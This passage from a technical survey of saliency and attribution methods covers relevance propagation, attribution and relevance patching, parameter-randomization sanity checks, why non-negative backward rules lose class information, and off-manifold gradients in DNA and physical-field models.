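| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, most of the improvement came from the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in linear layers and approaches the z-plus rule as that weight grows. The treatment of attention hardly mattered. AttnLRP also used the gamma rule, but only for images. On Wikipedia text, replacing constant attention with AttnLRP's attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the equal split in gated layers accounts for the rest of the improvement.

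The researchers also measured how often the token with the highest relevance score was part of the correct answer to a reading question. For the language model Mixtral 8x7b, this happened in 96% of cases with AttnLRP, 91% with gradient-weighted rollout and 50% with constant attention. For Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP and rollout both reached 94%. This test has the same limitation as the pointing game, because a model may rely on words outside the answer.

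Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of relevance propagation for transformers, including AttnLRP, ignore positional encoding, which represents the order of tokens, and that this violates conservation.

### Predicting the effect of swapping an activation

A backward pass also scores every hidden unit, so it is useful for finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. The direct method is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two similar prompts, replace one internal activation from the first run with the corresponding one from the second, and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component tested.

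Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the activation and L is the output measure, such as the difference between two logits. The derivative comes from the original prompt. This is the gradient multiplied by a difference from a reference, applied inside the network, with the second prompt as the reference. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

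The estimate fails when the output doesn't change linearly between the two activations. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 10, so the first has a weight of 0.99995. If the patch reverses the difference to −10, that weight falls almost to zero. But because the softmax is saturated, the fall estimated from the derivative is only 0.0009. A component that controls where the head attends would therefore seem not to matter. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components and proposed a correction for each.

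In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) kept the attribution patching formula but replaced the derivative with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Their method, relevance patching, holds the normalization scale and the factor in the activation function constant, and splits relevance equally at gates. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts built from sentences such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Ben". The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names' roles. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects from activation patching, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second in each pair of numbers. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the MLPs are the feed-forward layers between attention layers.

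| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
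| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the approximation may be inaccurate in much larger models. The comparison did not include Kramár and colleagues' corrected version of attribution patching.

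The tests used no special rule for attention, so the gains must come from the other rules. A saturated softmax still has a derivative near zero in this method, and the method would still give the wrong result for the example with reversed scores. The coefficients also depend only on the original prompt, whereas DeepLIFT's multipliers would depend on how each unit responds to both prompts.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. They kept only the features with the highest scores and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Relevance patching did about as well as Integrated Gradients with ten steps and required much less computation.

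### Constant attention in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how features inside a language model influence one another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, builds them for an 18-layer model. The method first replaces the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. It then fixes the attention weights and normalization scales at their values on the prompt.

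After these steps, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which a backward pass can compute. This is gradient times input, with the same two quantities held constant as in relevance propagation. But relevance propagation keeps the MLPs and uses a special backward rule for them, whereas an attribution graph replaces them and records any mismatch as an error node.

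Attribution graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends to a particular token, though they can show that a feature at one token influenced a feature at another through attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this gap with ACC++, a method that identifies the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

### Jacobian Scopes

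Some recent work on language models returns to the unmodified gradient but changes which quantity it explains. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) choose a direction v in the model's final hidden state y, compute the gradient of v·y with respect to each input token, and score the token by the gradient's length. In their Semantic Scope, v·y is the logit of a chosen word. The Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the whole distribution of predicted words. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, and the length of y controls how confident the prediction is.

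The experiments covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on English passages and German-to-English translation. For each method, the tests replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The baselines were random choice, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The best Scope did significantly better than the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won the other. The margins were often small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on English passages, the summary score (lower is better) was −1.32 for the Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random choice.

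The Fisher and Temperature Scopes usually matched or beat the methods that explain a particular word, even though the test measured the probability of a particular word. But the results don't show that modified rules are unnecessary, because the baselines included no form of relevance propagation, which had far outperformed gradient times input in the AttnLRP tests. The Scopes also can't separate evidence for a word from evidence against it, because the length of a gradient is never negative.

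### Recent methods for vision transformers

Gradient maps of vision transformers often show a grid that follows the patches the network divides the image into. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) try to remove this grid by splitting the gradient into two terms. They write each layer as F(x) = L(x)x + b, where L(x) is a linear operation that depends on the input. By the product rule, the derivative is L(x) plus a term for how L changes with x. DAVE drops the second term, which amounts to holding attention weights, normalization scales and activation factors constant. For the GELU at z = −1, it keeps 0.159 and drops −0.242.

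DAVE then computes the remaining term for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the results back, averages them and multiplies the average by the input. This mostly averages out any grid that stays in place while the image rotates. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the components they suppress contribute to the model's behaviour, but consider them uninformative about individual predictions. Suppressing them can therefore make a map cleaner without making it more faithful.

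They compared DAVE with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, AttnLRP and two other transformer methods on four vision transformers. DAVE scored highest on all four in a version of the pointing game, with results ranging from 51.3% (50.0% for the best baseline) to 65.8% (53.8% for the best baseline). It also had the largest share of its pixel scores inside the object's box on three of the four. When they deleted pixels starting with the lowest-ranked, the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE. Like the similar test of RectGrad, this shows which pixels can be deleted with little effect on the class probability.

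*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends the random walk of Excitation Backpropagation to a game between two players. Whenever the walk follows a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A unit's score is the weighted number of walks that pass through it during one player's turn minus the weighted number during the other's. One version of the game gives the exact gradient of a ReLU network, and another gives the alpha-beta rule. Changing the players' strategies produces new rules, such as one that concentrates the walks on the strongest connections. For transformers, the framework holds attention weights and normalization scales constant.

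In tests on 565 photographs with ViT-B/16, the best version of the new method placed 0.711 of its attribution inside the object's outline. The best baselines, AttnLRP and the gamma rule, both placed 0.644 there. The new method also beat DAVE. Letting the full gradient through attention lowered the score to 0.624, so treating attention as constant helped with localization. But AttnLRP was better at finding pixels whose removal lowered the network's output. It scored 6.43 on that measure, where lower is better, while the new method scored 7.48, or 6.78 with settings chosen for this kind of test.

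With this framework, researchers can compare the walks as well as the maps. Replacing the trained weights of ViT-B/16 with random ones changed the walks about as much as walks differ between fully random models. Yet the map from the basic alpha-beta version had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of the methods tested.

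## Whether the maps depend on the class and on the trained weights

A saliency map should change when a different class is explained or when the model's weights change. Neither requirement is absolute, because two classes can, in rare cases, depend on the same features in the same proportions. But a method whose map hardly ever changes can't show why a network preferred one class to another. Several modified backpropagation rules fail both requirements, largely because they discard negative signals.

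For example, suppose the weight of h₃ in the output of the two-pixel network changes from −1 to −3. At the input (2, 1), the output falls from 1 to −1. The gradient changes from (2, −2) to (2, −4), and DeepLIFT's scores under the Rescale rule change from (8/3, −5/3) to (8/3, −11/3). But the Guided Backpropagation map stays at (2, −1) and the Excitation Backpropagation map stays at (1, 0), because both methods ignore a negative output weight, whatever its size.

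### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the parameter randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed an image's saliency map with a trained network, replaced some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method can't help debug the network, because it would give a similar map for a network that had learned nothing.

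In the main version of the test, they randomized the output layer first and worked down toward the input. Randomizing all the trained weights in Inception V3 this way took 17 steps. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation, computed with both signed and absolute scores, compares how two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in each map. All of these measures were close to zero between real maps and pure noise, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

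Randomizing the weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. The maps from Guided Backpropagation did not appear to change at all, even with every layer randomized, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception V3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps also remained high when it was computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline came from multiplying by the image. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of a gradient, which also preserved much of the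 image's structure, especially when most of the pixels were zero. A person looking at such a map could easily miss that many of the network's weights were random.

The result for Guided Backpropagation was partly wrong. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, they got different maps and confirmed a bug in the original implementation that had kept the maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. The corrected maps still didn't change when the last layer was random, so the method fails the test for later layers, but its maps do depend on the early ones. This fits the reconstruction theory, in which the lower layers determine what part of the photograph gets through to the map.

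The bug may also have affected the most striking example in the original paper. Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights of a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the guided maps looked almost identical before and after.

### Random labels and an edge detector

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the labels in MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the random labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their correct labels should therefore differ between these networks and normally trained ones.

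The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The guided map also changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed sign, but the digit remained easy to recognize. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

They also compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the guided maps and highlighted features that seemed relevant to the predicted class, so a person who expects an explanation may see one there.

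To see where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. Each pixel away from the border affects nine ReLU units, and its derivative is

Σ aₖwₖ

where wₖ is the filter weight that connects the pixel to unit k, and aₖ is 1 if that unit is on and 0 if it is off. In an area of even colour, the same units are on around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. Near an edge, some of the units switch, and the derivative changes. Even an exact gradient can therefore trace the edges of an image in a network that has learned nothing.

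This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomization test, because a trained classifier may use edges, and a faithful map would then show them. Testing whether the edges in a map reflect training requires changing the network.

### Why products of non-negative matrices forget the class

Sixt and colleagues explained mathematically why the z-plus rule, which Excitation Backpropagation also uses, loses information about the class. At each layer, the rule multiplies the backward signal by a matrix Z. The entry in row i and column j is P(i | j), the share of unit j's signal that goes to unit i below. No entry is negative. For a network with n layers, the map for a starting signal v is

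Z₁Z₂…Zₙv

where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input. For class k, v has a single nonzero entry at position k, so the map is a multiple of column k of the product.

They prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as more matrices are multiplied. Every column of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector c, so multiplying the matrix by any signal gives a multiple of c. The class can therefore change only the scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the value of the logit, so a negative logit also reverses the map's sign.

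The proof is based on the angles between the columns of the matrix product. When the product is multiplied by another non-negative matrix, each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights. Such a sum points between the old columns, so the largest angle between any two columns can't grow. Sixt and colleagues proved that, apart from certain exceptions, this angle shrinks to zero as more matrices are multiplied.

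An example with two units per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer uses the matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and two classes start at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Difference in each entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.00243 |

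The difference between the two classes' maps starts as (1, −1), and each layer multiplies it by 0.3. After n layers, the maps differ by 0.3ⁿ in each entry, and both approach (4/7, 3/7) as n grows.

Negative weights can prevent this, but they don't always. If the 0.4 becomes −0.4, the maps after five layers are about (−0.14, 0.12) and (−0.16, −0.18), which are almost perpendicular, and pixel 2 now counts for class 1 and against class 2. But if both 0.3 and 0.4 become negative, the maps are (0.5725, −0.4275) and (−0.5700, 0.4300), which are nearly the same picture with opposite signs.

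The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no nonzero entry in common, which means that two upper units pass their signals to entirely different units below. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In a convolutional layer with 1-by-1 filters, each location has its own inputs, so the signals converge separately at each location and the class can still change each location's brightness. Larger filters overlap and gradually mix the locations.

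A network with 16 layers multiplies only a finite number of matrices, so it matters how quickly the product converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were the same to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

### Measuring the loss in real networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images. They compared the maps for the correct class and a random class. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical. After rescaling, their absolute differences added up to 0.000371.

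Randomizing the weights from the top down divided the methods into the same two groups. Some maps stayed nearly the same even when convolutional layers had random weights. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z-plus map, so the researchers compared both the new map and its sign-flipped version with the original and reported the higher similarity.

They also introduced a more direct measure, cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two lists of random numbers, sent both back through the network and measured the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A value of 1 means the signals point in the same direction and can differ only in scale. They used five random signals for each image and traced 1,000 paths.

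Every modified rule reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule with negligible ε, which is the same as gradient times input in these networks. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine similarity for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999, so six layers were enough for it to converge. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, despite its negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

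Guided Backpropagation, the deconvnet and RectGrad converged too, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Whether they set a signal to zero depends on the signal itself, so their backward pass isn't simply a product of matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues referred to the reconstruction theory.

Rebuffi and colleagues compared each method's maps for the most and least probable classes. At every layer of VGG-16, the two maps were about as similar for Guided Backpropagation as for plain Excitation Backpropagation. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation gave the correlations closest to zero. Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by hidden activations gave negative correlations, because features that favoured one class tended to count against the other.

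Sixt and colleagues suggested reasons why few people had noticed the problem. The photographs in standard datasets usually show one object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. And when a map looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network, since nobody knows what the correct map would be.

### Mixing positive and negative signals

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it keeps negative weights in every layer. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight reverses a signal's sign, so the two kinds keep influencing each other. To check this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, so that positive signals passed only along positive weights and negative signals only along negative ones. This version converged, as the theory predicts, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative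 entries.

Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation introduces negative values only at the last layer. In the example with two units, suppose the class sends its whole signal to unit 1 and its opposite sends its own to unit 2. The subtraction gives (1, −1), which five layers shrink to (0.00243, −0.00243). Rescaling makes the difference between the units clear again, which helps explain why the subtraction works so well in practice. But the matrices below the last layer are unchanged. With more than two units, the differences themselves often converge on one pattern, so many classes can again get similar maps. Sixt and colleagues concluded that in a network with more fully connected layers, contrastive maps would again stop depending on the class.

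Another repair uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed these maps, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the details within each region remained. On ResNet-50, the repair didn't prevent convergence across the image. The network's last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 locations, so a few overlapping filters are enough to mix them all.

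### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Several of these researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that does badly on the test, but their main objection doesn't depend on that method. It concerns the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

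(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the variances are equal and C is negligible, this factor is just the correlation between the patches. Random noise has an expected covariance of zero with everything. A method that ignored the network and produced new noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. The gradient is itself noisy in deep ReLU networks, so part of its good score may come from noise rather than from sensitivity to the weights.

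Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after the top layers are randomized, because much of the network's behaviour remains intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the grass should have a low score both before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above layer 12, the surface of a lake and other uniform areas remained irrelevant.

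In residual networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the relevance map barely changed. The map was right to change so little, because only the signal that passed through the random weights was different and most of the network's computation stayed the same.

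Their last argument applies to any ReLU network. Large activations tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random. Suppose there are two equally sized groups of activations, and every activation in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If random weights give the first group a positive weighted sum, the chance that the second group's sum exceeds it is at most about 3%. Upper layers with random weights may therefore compute something quite different but still depend mainly on the same parts of the image.

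Zheng and colleagues doubted that large activations were the cause. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The resulting maps differed for layers near the input but not for higher layers. This would follow if the backward pass made all starting signals converge toward the same map, so it counts against Binder and colleagues' explanation and fits that of Sixt and colleagues, at least for the z-plus rule.

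But Zheng and colleagues also disputed the rank-one explanation. They deleted most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers instead of randomizing them, for example keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, so some changes to the later layers do affect them. This limits the theorem more than it refutes it, because deleting nearly all connections can leave columns that are zero or have no entries in common, which the theorem excludes.

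The z-plus rule still fails the class test. That test compared two classes without randomizing any weights, and too little noise can't produce a similarity close to 1.

### Results that depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images originally used made the test misleading. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so the correct maps for both would be similar. ImageNet photographs cause the same difficulty because they usually show one central object.

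One group of researchers designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. The guided maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither resembled the map from a random network.

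Another task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only objects from one group of five classes determined the label. A ResNet18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from one without the additional training highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient gave similar results. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

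Their maps are good evidence that guided maps can reflect training, but the conclusion goes too far. They judged example maps by eye, and they compared networks whose weights differed in the lower layers as well as the upper ones. Guided Backpropagation responds to the lower layers, where a network trained to ignore baboons could stop passing on their features. The experiments therefore don't contradict the finding that guided maps ignore the last layer. They also don't test whether one network's map changes with the class.

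### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing the parameter randomization test proves only that a map depends on the weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a transformer image classifier. The maps changed greatly when all of HiT's blocks had random weights, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does rule out that the maps merely detect edges, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right regions, because maps of random noise would also have changed.

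Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest measuring the change only in features that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. These corrections would need adapting to each architecture. Zheng and colleagues mention other revisions that use sampling to reduce the effect of noise.

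Failing the randomization test is more informative if the network's output changed and the correct map should have changed with it. The failure then proves that the map leaves out what the randomized layers contribute, but not that the highlighted pixels are unimportant. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. A method can do well on this measure and still fail the class test, because in a photograph with one object, blurring the object lowers the probability of the correct class even if the map would have highlighted it for any class.

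A map that ignores the later layers may be enough for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease, where small local features already predict the diagnosis and the scan contains little evidence for anything else. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, however, the later layers have to separate the evidence for the two classes, and such a map can't show how they do it.

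## The argument that gradients point to impossible changes of the input

The plain gradient depends on the class and on the trained weights, so it avoids the main fault of Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backpropagation. One proposed reason its maps can still be hard to interpret is that much of the gradient corresponds to changes that no real input could undergo.

### Gradients of DNA sequences

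The problem is clearest with DNA because the constraint on the input is exact. A network usually receives each position in a sequence as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so an A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The numbers can also be fractions representing letter frequencies, but they always add up to 1.

Suppose that the gradient at one position is (5, 4, 4, 3). It is the sum of two parts:

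(5, 4, 4, 3) = (4, 4, 4, 4) + (1, 0, 0, −1)

The first part describes the effect of adding more of every letter at once, which is impossible because the numbers would no longer add up to 1. The second part describes replacing some T with A, which raises the output. The two parts are perpendicular, so the gradient's squared length is the sum of theirs, 64 + 2 = 66. About 97% of it therefore comes from the part that describes an impossible change.

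*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes the impossible part by subtracting the average of the four derivatives from each of them. The allowed combinations of four numbers form a flat, three-dimensional region called a simplex, and the subtraction removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to it. The predicted effect of a mutation stays the same. With the original gradient, changing an A to a T changes the output by about 3 − 5 = −2, and with the corrected one, by −1 − 1 = −2. But a map usually shows only the score of the letter that is present, which for the A in this example falls from 5 to 1.

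They tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences with known motifs planted in them, training each of four networks 50 times from different random weights. The correction made the maps match the planted motifs better for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. One of the three measures, cosine similarity, was bound to improve, because the correct scores at each position also added up to zero. The other two, which measured how well the scores separated motifs from background, also improved, although the correction did not guarantee that they would.

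In these maps, the gradient pointed more than 30° away from the simplex at about 20–40% of positions, more than 45° at 10–20% and more than 60° at 5–15%. At 45°, half of the gradient's squared length corresponds to impossible changes of the input. A random direction in four dimensions would exceed these angles 39%, 18% and 6% of the time, so the alignment is hardly better than chance, although Majdandzic and colleagues concluded that the learned functions largely align with the simplex. Networks that started from larger random weights had larger off-simplex components, which suggests that some of this component is left over from before training.

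Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction because it rarely made a map look worse, but they warn that it can't remove other kinds of noise. Even the corrected gradient describes a slight shift from one letter toward another, while a real position holds exactly one letter. Researchers can avoid both problems by changing each letter to each of the other three and rerunning the network every time, but a sequence of 200 letters needs 600 additional runs.

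### Word embeddings and physical fields

Language models have a similar problem that is harder to correct. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. GPT-2 Small's table, for example, has about 50,000 tokens with 768 numbers each. Almost any small step away from an embedding leads to a list that matches no token, so the gradient describes inputs that the model never receives. The attribution patching formula can estimate the effect of swapping two tokens, but the estimate may be poor because their embeddings can be far apart.

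In physical data, the constraint comes from correlations between values. If one point on a weather map warms up, its neighbours usually do too. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists such highly correlated inputs among the difficulties that explanation methods face in engineering.

As a simplified case, suppose two neighbouring points always have the same temperature. The three models in this table then give the same output for every realistic input.

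| Model | Gradient | Part along (1, 1) | Remaining part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (3, −2) | (½, ½) | (2½, −2½) |

Warming both points by one degree raises the output by 1 in every model. Yet the third model's gradient seems to show a strong contrast between the two points that no real weather could produce.

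Adding random noise to an input can also break these links between neighbours. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, added independent noise to the wind values in a neural weather model. In one example, the prediction changed by only about 1%, but the high scores moved elsewhere on the map. SmoothGrad averages such maps point by point, so it blurs features that have moved.

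### The data manifold and the tangent space

The data manifold is the low-dimensional part of input space that contains realistic inputs. The tangent space at an input contains the directions in which that input can change slightly and stay on the manifold. The off-manifold component of a map is the part perpendicular to the tangent space. For the two temperatures, the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂, and the tangent space contains only multiples of (1, 1). For a position in a DNA sequence, the simplex takes the place of the manifold, and the tangent space contains every list of four numbers that sums to zero.

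Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that a gradient-based map is more structured and explanatory when more of it lies in the tangent space. The argument behind this proposal has four premises:

1. Realistic inputs fill only a thin part of input space.
2. Each derivative in the gradient describes changing one input element alone, whether or not a realistic input could change that way.
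3. Training determines a model's behaviour mainly along realistic directions.
4. People can't interpret a change that no real input could undergo.

The argument's conclusion is that the off-manifold component makes gradient maps hard to interpret. Mathematical results support the premise about training, and user studies have tested the premise about human readers.

The claim that realistic inputs fill only a thin part of input space is exactly true for DNA and very plausible for photographs, since random pixels almost never look like a photograph. But nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold of photographs. To get a manifold they could measure, Bordt and colleagues generated images of digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. Each image had 1,024 pixels and lay on a manifold with 10 dimensions, but that number came from the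 design of the autoencoder rather than from handwriting. Real cameras also add slight noise to every pixel, so photographs vary a little in every direction, which makes off-manifold changes to them very unlikely rather than impossible.

A direction unrelated to the digits would have only about 1% of its squared length in the tangent space, since 10 / 1,024 is about 0.01. Bordt and colleagues found that the share for real gradients is clearly larger, so training aligns them with the manifold to some extent.

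The premise about derivatives is true by definition. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on which changes to the input it covers, and that the gradient covers arbitrary ones. They suggest that this is why gradient maps are diffuse, with high scores in parts of a photograph that contain no obvious information.

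But the gradient still gives the right answer for realistic changes. For any small change v, the output changes by the dot product of the gradient and v. If v lies in the tangent space, the gradient's off-manifold component contributes nothing. In the third temperature model, the gradient (3, −2) and the change (1, 1) give 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. The difficulty arises when a person reads the scores one at a time, or takes the whole map as a picture of the pattern the network detects.

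The conclusion also depends on the premise about training. Without it, the off-manifold component could be zero, as it is for the model that averages the two temperatures. Even a map with no off-manifold component may explain nothing. Bordt and colleagues found that even random directions within the tangent space look structured, though they need not be related to the classification. Alignment with the manifold is therefore at most a necessary condition for a good explanation.

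### Adversarial examples

The main objection to this argument is that a model may really respond to unrealistic changes of the input. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer, suggest that image classifiers do. A map that shows such a change may be unreadable but still faithful to the model.

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that adversarial examples are closely related to gradient maps. In a ReLU network, if no unit switches between the original and the altered image, the smallest change that alters the answer lies exactly along the gradient. For example, the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ outputs 1 at (1, 1). The shortest step that brings the output to 0 is (−3/13, 2/13), with a length of about 0.28. A realistic step has to lower both temperatures to 0, a length of about 1.41.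 The unrealistic step is about a fifth as long but has the same effect, and someone who wants to know how the model could fail needs to know about it.

To get changes that would work as explanations, Elliott and colleagues added a penalty for altering the network's intermediate layers. With the penalty, the changes were concentrated on the object instead of scattered across the image. The measured benefit was smaller than the visual one. Even with the best settings for each, the success rate in the pointing game rose only from 83.4% to 85.1% at the original image size, and from 87.1% to 90.8% with resized images.

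Fluid simulations provide more direct evidence that an odd-looking gradient can be faithful. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of four neural networks with those of a physical simulation. The networks were trained to predict convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below, and all four had average errors below about 12% over 100 time steps. Each gradient measured how the temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead depended on the earlier state of the fluid. The average cosine similarity between the network's gradient and the simulation's was about 0.8 for one network, 0.5 for another and 0.3 for the remaining two, one of which had the second most accurate forecasts.

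When Chen and colleagues changed the starting state and ran the networks again, each network's gradient closely predicted how that network's forecast would change, although it was wrong about how the fluid would change. The comparison doesn't separate realistic changes from unrealistic ones, so some of the errors about the fluid may concern changes that a real fluid could undergo. But it shows that a gradient that makes no physical sense can correctly describe a model with accurate forecasts.

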